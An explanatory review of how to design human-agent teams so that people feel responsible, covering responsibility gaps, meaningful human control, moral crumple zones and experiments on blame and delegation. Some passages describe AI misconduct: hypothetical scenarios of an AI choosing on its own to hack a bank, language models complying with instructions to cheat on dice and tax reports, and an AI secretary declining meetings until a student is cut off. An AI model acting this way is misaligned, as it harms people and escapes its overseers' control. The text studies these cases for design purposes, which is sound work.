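# Designing human-agent teams so that people feel responsible for the agent's behaviour and the team's decisions

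## What it means to feel responsible for an agent's behaviour

In a human-agent team, one or more people and one or more AI agents work on a shared task, and each can affect the outcome. Researchers and companies have brought such agents into healthcare, driving and defence, where bad decisions can kill people. Software has no legal standing, so a person usually has to answer for what the team decides. But that person may not feel responsible for what the agent does. Whether they do depends a good deal on how the designer has divided the work.

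In a hospital during a pandemic, two patients might need intensive care when only one bed is free. An agent scores each patient on the severity of their symptoms and on priorities that the doctor stated beforehand in a questionnaire, such as whether to favour patients with children. The scores are equal, so the agent follows its rule for ties and gives the bed to the first patient before the doctor looks at the screen. *Moral Decision Making in Human-Agent Teams* (van der Waa, Verdult and colleagues, 2021) describes a simulation of triage, the sorting of patients by the care they need, in which one agent had this rule and another passed both patients to the human instead.

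The doctor is presumably accountable, because the second patient's family will want an explanation from her. It is harder to say who had control. She chose the priorities, but the scores tied, and a rule that a programmer had written earlier, without knowing either patient, broke the tie. Nobody may feel responsible, since the doctor did not choose between the patients and the programmer only wrote a line of code. Or the doctor may feel strongly responsible, even though there was nothing she could have done.

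### Accountability, control and the feeling of responsibility

A person is accountable for a decision if others can make that person explain it and bear its consequences, whatever the person feels about it. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021), in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, use Mark Bovens's account, in which an actor owes a forum an explanation, the forum may question and judge the actor, and the actor may face consequences. They add a milder, everyday form, in which friends or colleagues ask each other for reasons with no thought of punishment. Liability is narrower and covers what someone owes under the law. Cañas (2022), in *AI and Ethics When Human Beings Collaborate With AI Agents*, notes that Spanish has a single word for accountability, responsibility and liability, and thinks this causes some of the confusion in the debate.

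Control is a question about causes, and the answer need not agree with anyone's job description. Douer and Meyer (2019), in *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making*, separate role responsibility (the duties an operator has) from causal responsibility (what the operator actually contributes to the outcome). For yes-or-no decisions they calculate the second as a ratio:

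Resp(X) = H(X|Y) / H(X)

X is the human's choice, Y is the machine's output, and H is Shannon entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits. H(X|Y) is the uncertainty about the human's choice that remains when the machine's output is known, and the ratio of H(X|Y) to H(X) is the human's share. The ratio is 0 if a doctor always does what the machine indicates, and 1 if her choices have no statistical connection with its output. Suppose the machine recommends intensive care for half of the patients, and the doctor departs from its recommendation in one case out of ten, equally often in each direction. Knowing the output then reduces the uncertainty about her choice from 1 bit to about 0.47, so her share is about 0.47. The measure shows how someone can sign every decision while contributing almost nothing to any of them, but it is a weak moral guide because a doctor who tossed a coin would get the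 maximum score of 1.

Felt control is how much a person believes she can steer the team's decisions. It can be lower or higher than her actual control. In the triage simulation, health professionals supplied the priorities that two of the agents applied. Some noticed the agents following these priorities, but this did not make any of them feel in control.

A sense of responsibility is a person's feeling that a decision or outcome is theirs to answer for and put right. Psychologists have mostly studied a related experience, the sense of agency, which is the feeling of controlling events through one's own actions. It has two layers. One is an immediate feeling that "I did that", which experimenters measure indirectly, by how close together in time an action and its effect seem to the person. The other is a judgement made afterwards. Didion, Garaialde and Coyle (2026), in *Judgement and the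 Feeling of Agency When Instructing a Computer to Act*, found that the two can differ. People who gave a computer an instruction had the immediate feeling for its first response but not for the final outcome. When asked afterwards, they judged that they had caused the outcome, provided that their instruction was specific and the outcome meant something to them. So a doctor who says she feels responsible for an agent may be reporting a judgement rather than an immediate feeling, and a designer may be able to encourage that judgement even when the feeling is missing. *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-Human teams* (2026) also found that people assign more responsibility to a human who works beside an AI than to one who works beside another human.

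### Looking forward and looking back

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy observes that "What is a person responsible for?" can be a question about fault or credit for something that has already happened, or about duties, such as a parent's responsibility to care for a child. The first kind of responsibility is backward-looking and means answering for what happened, while the second is forward-looking and means seeing to it that things go well. The doctor has a forward-looking responsibility to find out before the shift how the agent breaks ties, and a backward-looking responsibility to explain to a family afterwards why their relative did not get the bed.

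A person who neglects a forward-looking duty can deserve blame for the result. *The Conflict Between Explainable and Accountable Decision-Making Algorithms* (2022) gives the case of someone who takes responsibility for ensuring that an algorithm does not discriminate against women. If an audit later finds that it favours men, blaming that person is appropriate. Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026), in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, go further and argue that the forward-looking duty determines what a person has to answer for. They imagine the head of a research group whose AI secretary handles dozens of messages an hour and, by declining one meeting after another, gradually cuts a student off from supervision. She could not have foreseen or checked each refusal, but on their view her responsibility depends instead on whether her instructions protected what her role required her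 to protect, and whether she inspected the results often enough.

A person can answer for a decision without taking the blame for it. In Baum and colleagues' terms, the doctor could justify the allocation (the first patient was the right choice) or excuse it (it was the wrong choice, but she had no reasonable way of knowing how the agent broke ties). Blame becomes a question only if she can do neither. The distinction also matters for feeling responsible. A person may accept that an agent's decisions are hers to explain and correct without believing that every bad outcome is her fault, and designers should aim for that acceptance.

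### The responsibility gap

A responsibility gap arises when something goes wrong because of a machine's behaviour and no person can fairly be held responsible for it. The philosopher Andreas Matthias introduced the term in 2004. He argued that people are culpable for an outcome only if they could have predicted and controlled it, and that neither the maker nor the user can predict or control the behaviour of machines that keep learning after they leave the factory. He concluded that nobody is culpable for what such machines do, and that society must either accept this or do without them.

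Some philosophers think AI raises no new problem of responsibility. Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller argued in 2016 that we accept bridge collapses that are nobody's fault, so long as the builders took every reasonable precaution. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci agree that some gaps in culpability are tolerable, but reply that the comparison comes close to assuming what it should prove, because we know what reasonable care is for bridges but dispute what it is for AI. Baum and colleagues deny that responsibility requires control over the particular event. They argue that whoever sets an agent to work is answerable for the harm it does, even if she was not at fault, because she had an earlier opportunity to take precautions against that type of harm. On this account there is often too much responsibility rather than too little, because the user and the maker may each be fully answerable for the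 same harm. Their argument establishes that someone is answerable, but it leaves open who must pay compensation and does nothing to make the answerable person feel answerable.

That last omission matters most to a team designer. Matthias's argument hardly applies to the hospital bed, because the agent followed a handful of fixed rules, did no learning during the task, and anyone who had read the rules could have predicted the result. But even a fully predictable machine can leave what Santoni de Sio and Mecacci call a gap in active responsibility, which they describe alongside gaps in culpability and in moral and public accountability. Active responsibility is forward-looking, and the gap arises when the people who design or use a system don't know that they have a duty to prevent it from doing harm, or know it but lack the ability or motivation to act on it.

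### Meaningful human control

The standard proposal for avoiding such gaps is to keep the machine under meaningful human control. The phrase comes from the debate on autonomous weapons, where it won wide support before anyone had defined it precisely. In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) argue that the system must meet two conditions, tracking and tracing. They say that having a human "in the loop" is not enough, since that person may only press a button whenever a light comes on. They also say that the human does not have to act close to the event in time or space.

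A system meets the tracking condition if it responds to the moral reasons of the relevant people and to the facts that bear on those reasons. The test is whether the system would have behaved differently if the reasons or the facts had been different. One of their examples is an image classifier that tells wolves from huskies without a mistake, but does so by responding to the snow in the background, which most of the wolf photographs happened to have. It would label a husky in snow as a wolf, so good results do not prove that a system meets the condition. The rule for ties in the hospital fails in the same way. Even if the second patient had had a much better chance of surviving with intensive care, and the doctor would have thought this decisive, the first patient would still have got the bed.

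The tracing condition requires at least one person who designs or uses the system to be in a position to understand two things: what the system can do and what effects it may have, and that others may legitimately hold that person to account for those effects. The idea comes from cases like drunk driving, where the driver cannot control the car at the moment of the crash but is responsible for the crash because he chose to drink earlier. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven insist that the same person must have both kinds of understanding. They describe programmers who know the limits of a weapon but leave responsibility for its use to the commanders, and commanders who accept the responsibility but overrate the weapon. Because each group relies on the other, no one satisfies the condition. The same could easily happen in a hospital if a programmer assumes that doctors will catch the ties and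 a doctor assumes that the agent has some sensible way of resolving them.

The two conditions ensure that the system's conduct can be attributed to somebody, but they don't guarantee that it is good. A system can faithfully track the reasons of a commander who intends a war crime.

The doctor has to understand the agent to be the person that tracing requires, and designers usually try to help her with explanations. Four kinds of explanation recur in work on human-agent teams. Van der Waa and colleagues used the first three and proposed the fourth.

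- A confidence explanation states how sure the agent is, for instance by giving the number of similar past cases in which it was right.
- A feature attribution shows which facts of the situation weighed most in the agent's output, such as age or the severity of symptoms.
- A contrastive explanation gives the reasons for one option instead of a particular other: why this patient and not that one.
- A consequence explanation sets out what may follow, good and bad, from each option or from an instruction that the person is about to give.

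She cannot study an explanation for every patient, so it helps to know which decisions deserve her attention. Some systems predict a score for a decision's moral sensitivity, which is how strongly it affects people's welfare, rights or values. Deciding who gets the last bed in intensive care would score high. Even then, she may not study the explanation because of automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's suggestion without checking it. Cañas describes two resulting errors. People miss a problem because the machine did not report it, or they do what the machine recommends although other information contradicts it.

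### Why the feeling matters to a designer

Van der Waa and colleagues argue that people who do not feel responsible for an agent's behaviour will lack the motivation to exercise the control they need to exercise, even if they have the authority to overrule the agent and are told that they are accountable. A doctor's authority to overrule an agent, for example, has no effect until someone checks what the agent is doing, notices a mistake and steps in. All of this takes effort at a moment when she has little to spare, and they argue that her interest in avoiding trouble will not be enough to make her do it.

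In interviews, seven health professionals who had worked through a simulated triage said they felt responsible for the decisions they made themselves, but not for all of the team's decisions. Making them formally accountable for the agent's behaviour evidently did not make them feel responsible for it. The experimenters had told them to be critical because they would be responsible for the agent's behaviour, but some still relied on the agent's judgement more than their own.

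It is less certain that not feeling responsible caused the lack of control. The participants felt least responsible when they could only watch the agent and could not overrule it, which suggests that a lack of control also weakens the feeling of responsibility. Four of them attributed their low motivation to supervise to the stress and pace of the task. Seven interviews cannot separate these possibilities, but Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven had already reached a similar position by analysing the concept of control. They wrote that tracing requires people who are "capable and motivated" to prevent bad outcomes before they occur, and that a system may fall outside meaningful human control if its commanders do not perceive its actions as their own, however strict their legal duties. If that is right, the sense of responsibility is part of control itself, so designers who ignore it have not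 fully established human control.

However, people can feel too responsible. The same health professionals wanted to make as many decisions as possible even when their workload was already high, and van der Waa and colleagues warn that people who feel responsible need protection from this tendency. In triage, patients get worse while they wait for a doctor who insists on deciding every case herself. Similarly, Douer and Meyer found in the laboratory that participants who were poor at a classification task relied too little on a system that was much better at it, and took on more responsibility than was optimal.

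A design may also be unfair if it makes people feel responsible for something they cannot control. Van de Poel and Sand note the common assumption that we cannot be responsible for things beyond our control. Baum and colleagues worry about documents and inspection records that create an appearance of control without changing what the system does. If the hospital had the doctor sign each of the agent's bed allocations after the agent had made them, she might well feel more responsible for them, even though her signature could not change which patient got the bed.

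## When people feel more or less responsible beside a machine

The doctor's sense of responsibility should grow with her influence over the outcome, so a designer needs to know what raises or lowers that sense. The experiments seem at first to disagree. When people read about a mistake made by a human and an AI, they give the human a larger share of the responsibility than they would if the AI were another person. In the laboratory, however, people feel less in control when a robot can act too, and they cheat more when they can get a machine to do it for them.

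### Blame for a shared mistake

*AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-Human teams* (Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues, 2026) reports four online studies with 1,801 participants in total. Participants read about a two-member team at a bank that decided how much to lend to each applicant. The first member was always human, either the participant or somebody else depending on the version, and the partner was either an AI system or another human. Participants then learned that an internal investigation had held the team responsible for an error, such as setting clients' borrowing limits by their backgrounds instead of their ability to repay. The story did not indicate which member had caused the error. Participants divided the responsibility between the two members on a slider from 0 to 100, where a higher number assigned more of it to the first member.

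| Study | Participants | First member | Error | Score beside an AI | Score beside a human | Difference | Effect size (d) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 302 | Participant | Discrimination | 47.8 | 40.8 | 7.0 | 0.24 |
| 2 | 602 (both errors) | Somebody else | Falsified client finances | 64.6 | 51.4 | 13.2 | 0.71 |
| 2 | | Somebody else | Wrong file numbers | 65.0 | 53.8 | 11.1 | 0.60 |
| 3 | 296 | Participant | Loans beyond clients' means | 58.9 | 48.5 | 10.4 | 0.52 |
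| 4 | 601 (both versions) | Participant | Discrimination | 55.6 | 45.3 | 10.3 | 0.46 |
| 4 | | Somebody else | Discrimination | 64.1 | 55.1 | 9.0 | 0.40 |

The effect size d is the difference divided by the typical spread of individual answers. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. The largest difference is listed as 14.2 points in the paper's overview table, but the averages in the text and the later calculations are consistent with 13.2. Participants assigned more responsibility to the human beside an AI in every comparison, whether the error was serious or trivial.

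This is surprising, because people usually shift blame away from themselves, and an AI seems easy to blame. The first study is weaker evidence, though, because participants paired with an AI gave themselves 47.8 out of 100, slightly less than half. The AI only brought them closer to an even split. In the third and fourth studies, participants paired with an AI did take more than half. Answers also varied much more when the partner was an AI. In the falsification case, the standard deviation was about 23 points, compared with 11 when the partner was human. Some participants must have given the human nearly all the responsibility while others blamed the AI, so a designer cannot assume that a particular doctor will react like the average participant.

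Nyilasy and colleagues attribute the effect to perceived autonomy, or how free each member seems to be to choose its actions. They reason that people see an AI as bound by its instructions and narrow role, and so see the human as the one who could have questioned or overruled it. In the second study, participants used sliders to compare the two members' autonomy. The human scored about 71 beside an AI and about 53 beside another human. Averaged over both errors, having an AI teammate instead of a human one raised the human's responsibility by 12.2 points. A mediation analysis, which estimates how much of an effect passes through an intermediate factor, attributed 5.3 of those points to perceived autonomy.

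They also tested two rival explanations, and the results supported neither. The first was that working with an AI threatens people's self-worth, so they own up to mistakes to compensate. But the AI did not make participants feel significantly more threatened, and those who did feel threatened took less responsibility. The second was that people excuse the AI because it lacks a mind. Participants did rate the AI lower on abilities such as planning and telling right from wrong, but these ratings did not predict how they divided the responsibility.

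The evidence that perceived autonomy explains the effect is suggestive but incomplete. Participants rated autonomy after they had assigned responsibility, so some may have chosen a rating that justified the answer they had just given. Perceived autonomy accounted for less than half of the effect. The second study asked only about someone else's responsibility, so it cannot show that perceived autonomy affects how responsible people hold themselves.

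A machine's apparent competence may also matter, but in the opposite direction. In *Anthropomorphism-based causal and responsibility attributions to robots* (2023), people played a game with a robot and couldn't tell which of them had caused the outcome. The more agency they saw in the robot, the less they thought it had caused the outcome. Agency here meant abilities such as memory and planning. These were useful in the game, so participants may have assumed that a robot with them was not at fault. The pattern did not appear with a human or computer partner. If it holds elsewhere, people would blame an agent more if it seemed free to choose, but would look for their own mistakes if it only seemed competent.

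The main limitation for a team designer is that the loan studies measured blame after an error, and a loan officer who would accept the blame might still never have checked the AI's work. The participants also only imagined working with an AI, in a single line of business, and Nyilasy and colleagues did not publish their hypotheses and planned analyses in advance. In van der Waa and colleagues' triage simulation, health professionals worked with an agent and felt less responsible for its decisions than for their own.

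### When the machine chooses the means

The loan stories did not specify who had done what, whereas Carro and Lagnado (2026) described each party's part exactly in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*. Their five experiments, each with 50 to 160 British and American participants, used scenarios in which an AI or a person hacked into a bank and caused millions of dollars in losses. Participants rated how much each party had caused the losses and how much blame it deserved. They rated each party on a separate scale from 0 to 100, so raising one party's score did not force them to lower another's.

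When participants read that a user had told the AI to make money by hacking the bank, they gave the user 87 points of blame and the AI 47. When the user only told it to "generate money quickly" and the AI decided to hack the bank, the user's blame fell to 50 and the AI's rose to 74. A third group read that the AI had also picked the goal, because it wanted money to gain influence. This group gave almost the same scores as the second, 49 for the user and 73 for the AI. So it mattered who chose the wrongful means, but letting the AI choose the goal too made little further difference.

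This experiment is better evidence than the mediation analysis in one respect, because Carro and Lagnado varied the AI's freedom themselves. But they also changed the user's intentions. The user who ordered the hacking meant to steal, while the one who asked for money had no criminal plan. The experiment therefore cannot separate the effect of the AI's freedom from that of the user's intentions.

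Carro and Lagnado then swapped the roles, so that the AI gave the instruction and the human did the hacking. The table gives the average blame for whoever held each role.

| Role | Blame if human | Blame if AI |
|---|---|---|
| Orders the other to hack the bank | 87 | 57 |
| Hacks the bank as ordered | 87 | 47 |
| Asks the other only to make money | 50 | 26 |
| Decides to hack the bank, and does it | 94 | 74 |

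The human received 20 to 40 points more than the AI in the same role, which fits Nyilasy and colleagues' results. Carro and Lagnado also suspect that perceived autonomy is the reason, although they did not measure perceived control. But the difference between roles can be larger than the difference between humans and AIs. An AI that chose to hack the bank received more blame than a user who had only asked for money.

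Participants also blamed the user less when other parties were involved. In one version, the AI's developer had skipped adequate safety tests, and the user had gone grocery shopping while the AI worked, although the developer expected users to supervise it continuously. Despite his absence, the user's blame was 36, compared with 50 in the earlier version without the developer, while the AI's ratings hardly changed. In another version, the AI consisted of a language model that planned the theft and a separate tool that carried it out, and the user's blame was only 28. Hospitals will often buy systems made of several agents from an outside supplier. These results suggest that the more parties people can see in such a system, the less they will hold its supervisor responsible, even if his duties stay the same. The results don't show whether the supervisor himself would feel less responsible,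 because participants only judged a stranger.

### Feeling less in control beside a robot

Evidence about people's own experience comes mostly from simple games. In *Attribution of intentional agency towards robots reduces one’s own sense of agency* (2020), Ciardo, Beyer and colleagues had 30 people watch a balloon inflate towards a pin on a screen. They could stop it by tapping a cube. The longer they waited to tap, the fewer points they lost, but they lost the most if the balloon burst. They played half of the rounds alone. In the other half, a small toy robot called Cozmo could also stop the balloon, and if it did, the participant lost nothing. After each round, participants rated how much control they had felt over the number of points they lost, from 1 (none) to 8 (full).

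When participants stopped the balloon themselves, they felt slightly less control if the robot could have acted than if they were playing alone, even though the robot did nothing in these rounds. Their average ratings were 6.23 with the robot and 6.50 alone. They also lost slightly fewer points with the robot, so poor results cannot explain the lower ratings.

Ciardo and colleagues ran two further experiments to find out why. In one, they replaced the robot with a faulty air pump that sometimes broke down and stopped inflating the balloon. Participants' ratings of how much control they felt did not differ significantly between the faulty pump (5.72) and a working one (5.82). In the other, 26 participants played with the robot on one day and a human on another. Their ratings fell from 6.58 alone to 6.28 with a partner, and the type of partner made no significant difference. Ciardo and colleagues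 conclude that when people see a partner as an agent with intentions, unlike a pump, they automatically think about what it might do. This interferes with planning their own action and makes them feel less in control of the result.

The drop is only about 0.3 points on an eight-point scale, and participants rated their control rather than their responsibility. Ciardo and colleagues also did not directly test whether the robot lowered the ratings more than the pump did. They think the robot's physical presence may have been crucial, so an agent that exists only on a hospital's screens might have a weaker effect or none. Still, the result is a reason to be careful about letting a human and an agent compete to make the same decision, because the human may feel less control over it even when she acts first.

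Seeing intentions in a robot can also make people feel that they share agency with it. Navare, Ciardo and colleagues (2024), in *When performing actions with robots*, found that people had a stronger sense of acting jointly with a humanoid robot if the researchers had first presented it as an intentional agent. People can also have a vicarious sense of agency, experiencing another's action somewhat as their own, which experimenters also infer from the perceived timing of actions and effects. *Human-likeness and attribution of intentionality predict vicarious sense of agency* (2022) reports this effect for a humanoid robot's actions. Pascolini, Bayliss and colleagues, in *Observed non-humanoid robot actions induce vicarious agency when perceived as social actors*, found it with Cozmo, a robot that does not look human, but the effect was weaker in people who had handled Cozmo as a mechanical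 object than in those who had played a social game with it.

So the same belief about a robot may weaken the feeling that "I controlled this" and strengthen the feeling that "we did this". Giving an agent a personality for that reason would be rash, because misperceiving an interval of a fraction of a second is poor evidence that someone is ready to correct the agent's mistakes. Didion and colleagues recommend that designers stop relying on an instinctive sense of agency and get people to reflect on their actions and judge their responsibility deliberately.

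### Vague instructions and dishonesty

People who instruct a machine may also behave worse if they don't have to spell out what they want. In *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025) paid participants for each of ten die rolls according to the number they reported, from one cent for a 1 to six cents for a 6, so participants could earn more by lying. One group reported the rolls themselves. The others had a machine report for them, and instructed it in one of three ways, which differed in how explicitly someone who wanted to cheat had to ask for false reports.

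| How the participant reported | What a cheat had to do | Honest participants |
|---|---|---|
| In person | Enter a false number | About 95% |
| Rules for the machine | State which false number to report for a given roll | About 75% |
| Training data for the machine | Choose a set of examples that contained false reports | About 50% |
| A goal for the machine | Turn a dial from "maximize accuracy" towards "maximize profit" | About 15% |

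These figures come from an experiment with 597 people who had no choice about delegating and a second with 801 people, in which those assigned a machine could choose whether to use it. The results were nearly identical. Köbis and colleagues attribute them to people's dislike of seeing themselves as dishonest, since a vague instruction lets people profit without putting the lie into words.

Köbis and colleagues had also predicted that more people would delegate to the machine when they could give it vague instructions, but about half of the participants delegated whichever method they had. People apparently took advantage of a vague interface when they had one, but did not seek one out. The figure for the dial probably exaggerates the dishonesty, because only one of its seven settings counted as honest and a participant who left it somewhere in the middle counted as a partial cheat. The main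 findings still held when the researchers analysed the size of the reported rolls instead.

Whether the agent is a machine seems to matter less than the form of the instruction. In a third experiment, 390 people wrote instructions in ordinary language for both a human and a machine. About a quarter of the instructions asked for some cheating, roughly the same share as when people wrote rules, and there was no evidence that people asked the machine to cheat more than the human. In a similar game about reporting income for tax, people wanted the machine to declare 83% of their income and the human 85%. But contrary to what Köbis and colleagues expected, people who wrote explicit rules were still less honest than those who reported in person, so delegating may have some effect of its own.

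A human assistant is also more likely than a machine to refuse. People followed about 25% to 40% of the instructions to cheat as much as possible, even though the experimenters paid them to comply. Four language models from 2023 and 2024 followed about 60% of such instructions in the tax game and 95% in the die game. Today's models may behave differently. But if a machine complies, nobody is likely to object after the person gives the instruction, so it matters a good deal whether she understood what she was asking for.

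Köbis and colleagues asked participants how guilty and how responsible they felt, but found no clear interpretation of the answers. Their experiments therefore show what people do with a vague interface, but not whether they do it because they feel less responsible. The practical implication for a designer is the same either way. A doctor who sets an agent's priorities with a dial between "faster" and "fairer" can avoid deciding which patients will lose out, but she has to decide if the hospital asks her which of two particular patients should get the bed.

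### Which explanations have experimenters tested?

Some of the apparent conflict arises because the studies made different comparisons. Ciardo and colleagues compared having a partner with acting alone, while Nyilasy and colleagues compared an AI partner with a human one. Sharing a task may well make people feel less responsible, but with a smaller reduction when the partner is an AI. An experiment that asked people how responsible they felt when acting alone, with a human and with an AI could settle this, but neither team ran one.

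The difference between how people judge themselves and how they judge others doesn't explain why an AI partner raises responsibility in one experiment and lowers felt control in another. In Nyilasy and colleagues' fourth study, participants put about nine points less responsibility on themselves than on a stranger, but an AI partner raised the score by about the same amount whether they were rating themselves or the stranger.

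Influence over the outcome probably explains more. Readers of Carro and Lagnado's story blamed the user far less when the AI chose the means, but his intentions had changed too, so the test doesn't isolate the effect of influence on blame. Influence cannot explain the results of the balloon game, because participants were equally able to stop the balloon with or without the robot, and the lower ratings came from rounds in which they stopped it. Participants did feel more in control when they lost fewer points, although the exact loss was partly random. A designer who asks a doctor how much control she had should therefore expect a higher answer after a good outcome.

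The wording of the question could account for some of the increase that Nyilasy and colleagues found. Suppose people think a loan officer deserves 50 points of blame whether her partner is a human or an AI, and that a human partner also deserves 50 but an AI only 30. If people rated each partner on a separate scale, the officer would score 50 in both teams. If they used a slider to divide the blame between the two, she would score 50 beside a human and about 63 beside an AI, since 50 is about 63% of 80. She would appear more responsible only because people blame the AI less. This would reproduce most of the difference in the second study. None of the four loan studies used separate scales, so they cannot rule out this explanation. Carro and Lagnado did use separate scales, but had no team of two humans for comparison.

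Role clarity is the most useful explanation for a designer, but these experiments tested it least. Nyilasy and colleagues left the roles vague and Carro and Lagnado made them explicit, but the two teams also used different stories, questions and crimes, so the difference between their results is only weak evidence that role clarity matters. In *Low-rank human-like agents are trusted more and blamed less in human-autonomy teaming* (2024), human-like agents with a low rank received less blame. This fits the idea that people excuse those who have little freedom to choose, but it doesn't show that the blame moved to the human in charge. Nyilasy and colleagues expect their effect to depend on whether the human can overrule the AI and whether rules require her approval. They suggest that it might even reverse if the AI had broad authority while the human had to follow a fixed procedure. Their studies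 did not vary these conditions.

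## Giving the human a role they can answer for

People probably feel more responsible when they have a clear role and real influence over the outcome, so a designer should settle both before working on interfaces or explanations. The designer first lists everything the person must answer for, then checks whether, for each item, the person has the authority to change the outcome, the ability to judge when it needs changing, the information to make that judgement, and enough time. If something is missing, the designer has to supply it or make somebody else answerable for that item.

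The list should also make clear where the person's decisions end. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026), a paper about testing how well people work with AI, argues that people must be able to tell which decisions are theirs, even when the AI confidently offers to make them. A loan officer whose agent offers to "take care of" a difficult applicant may let it decide without noticing that the decision was hers.

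### Four properties of a team under human control

In *Meaningful human control*, Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues (2022) translate the tracking and tracing conditions into four properties that engineers can design for. They derived the properties from discussions among engineers, philosophers and designers rather than from experiments. They hold that a system that completely lacks any one of the four is not under meaningful human control, but that a system with all four may still fall short. One of their two test cases is a hiring system that scores applicants' video interviews on facial expressions, word choice and tone of voice. The employer sets a pass mark, and nobody receives an explanation of the scores.

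The first property is an explicit moral operational design domain. Makers of automated cars define an operational design domain, meaning the roads and conditions in which the automation is supposed to work, and a human driver is responsible outside it. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues add the situations in which a system ought to work. For example, a hammer can injure someone, but that isn't an acceptable use of it. For the hiring system, the relevant moral reasons might include reducing discrimination and letting applicants decide how to present themselves, and these can conflict. Software can enforce some limits, as flight controls do when they block commands that would take an aircraft outside its safe range. But moral limits are vaguer and people disagree about them, so humans should decide whether to depart from them and whether to use the agent at all.

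The second property is that the humans and the agent have compatible pictures of the task, of who does what, and of each other's limits. It is dangerous, for example, if a driver believes the car is in control while the car's software treats the driver as in control. In hiring, a mismatch is more likely to come from words such as "teamwork" and "creativity", which can mean different things to the employer, the applicant and the people who trained the software. If the software's score doesn't measure what the employer means by teamwork, the employer can hardly answer for choosing the best team players.

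The third property matters most when writing a role. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues take it from earlier work by Frank Flemisch and others on human-machine systems, and it amounts to an ordering:

responsibility ≤ authority ≤ ability

People should answer only for tasks they have the authority to perform, and should have authority only over tasks they are able to perform. Being able to perform a task requires tools and time as well as skill. A driver cannot avoid a danger if the car has no steering wheel or alerts her only at the last second. An employer cannot take candidates' scores into account if they arrive after the selection is over.

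Organisations often wrongly assume that a person given final authority also has the ability to use it. A manager may have the last word on every hire and still only sign what the system recommends. Ability can also decline after the system goes into use, as when a driver who rarely drives loses skill and awareness of the road, so the designer has to check it again later. *Principles and Framework for the Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control* (Calvert, 2025) reviews work on contestable AI, meaning systems whose decisions people can challenge, and similarly reports that anyone who handles such challenges needs both the authority and the capability to alter the decision.

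The ordering limits how much responsibility a person may carry, but it still allows somebody with plenty of authority to carry none. In the hospital, the programmer who wrote the rule for ties had more control over the last bed than the doctor did, and nobody expected him to explain anything to the family. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues therefore add that people who exert more control should carry more responsibility. They also hold that only humans can have responsibility. So if a designer gives an agent authority over a decision, the role descriptions must name a person who answers for the decision.

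The fourth property does this through explicit links between the agent's actions and people who are aware of their moral responsibility. With a forward link, anyone making a decision with moral implications knows at the time that it has them, even if the agent carries the decision out later. With a backward link, others can easily trace an outcome to the human decisions behind it, which requires records of decisions about design and policy as well as use. In the hospital, a forward link would have made the programmer realise that he was choosing who gets a bed, and a backward link would have let someone answering the family's question find his rule and his name.

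Backward links get harder to maintain as more people and more pieces of technology contribute to an outcome, and Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues concede that they ask for more than the original tracing condition does. The forward link matters more for people's sense of responsibility, because it affects them while they can still choose differently. A log that a hospital consults only after a death does little to make anyone feel responsible beforehand.

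### The moral crumple zone

A role can break the ordering even if, on paper, a named person is in charge of everything. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes how a human operator with limited control takes the blame after an accident. This protects the reputation of the technology, much as a car's crumple zone protects the driver by absorbing the force of a crash.

One of Elish's cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A valve stuck open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level in the reactor core, so the operators inferred it from another tank, which stayed full. They concluded that there was too much water and shut off the backup pumps. Newspapers blamed human error. Elish accepts that the operators made the accident worse, but they acted on wrong information, and for weeks the plant's managers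 had put off dealing with the clogged pipe that started it.

Air France Flight 447 crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing 228 people. Ice had blocked the airspeed sensors, and the autopilot disconnected. Two fairly junior pilots, who had spent most of their flying hours monitoring automated Airbuses, then raised the nose when they needed to lower it. The aircraft hit the water four minutes and twenty seconds after the sensors froze. Airbus already knew that these sensors could ice up and had begun to replace them. But under the certification rules, an autopilot works correctly if it gives the pilot a specified time to take over, so under those rules only the pilots could have failed.

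Elish's concept suggests testing each duty in a role description by asking whether a person who did everything the role asks, with the information and time it provides, could have prevented the harm. If she could, making her answer for it may encourage her to take responsibility, but otherwise the duty only shifts liability onto her. The pilots are a hard case because a correct response was simple in theory and they probably had enough time, but years of automated flying had left them poorly prepared to find it. A designer who applies the test should therefore consider how well prepared the person will be after a year of working with the agent, rather than on the day she finishes training.

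The operator doesn't always take the blame. In the 1980s a radiation therapy machine called the Therac-25 gave patients massive overdoses, and the press blamed the computer. Elish points out that the technicians had no way to see the malfunction, and that by the time the accidents became public, months of inquiries had already traced the fault to the manufacturer. She expects operators to become crumple zones mainly after sudden, widely reported accidents. Her evidence is a close reading of a few famous cases and their press coverage, so it cannot show how common the pattern is.

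*Judging One's Own or Another Person's Responsibility in Interaction* (2022) concludes that when a system is much better than its user, the user may correctly feel that she contributes little. Outside observers, such as managers, may overestimate her contribution and blame her for a bad outcome even though she was right to trust the system.

### Does it help to tell people that they are responsible?

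Employers can easily tell people that they are responsible, and researchers have tested whether this makes people check a machine's work. Failing to check is a serious problem. In an experiment described in Skitka's *Automation*, a report for NASA, 80 students monitored gauges and a map in a simulated flight. Half of them had an automated aid that announced most events but failed to announce six. They missed 2.4 of those six on average, while students without the aid missed 0.2. The aid also gave six wrong instructions, and students followed an average of 3.9 of them, although the experimenters had told them that the gauges were always right but the aid was not always right. The aid was still worth having, since students who used it responded correctly to 89 of 100 events and the others to 84.

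In 2000 Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick reported that accountability could reduce such errors in simulated flights. Kupfer, Prassl and colleagues (2023) note in *Check the box!* that it did so when people had to answer for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions. It therefore matters what a role makes people answer for. An officer who answers mainly for how many cases she closes has little reason to check the agent, and some reason not to, since checking takes time.

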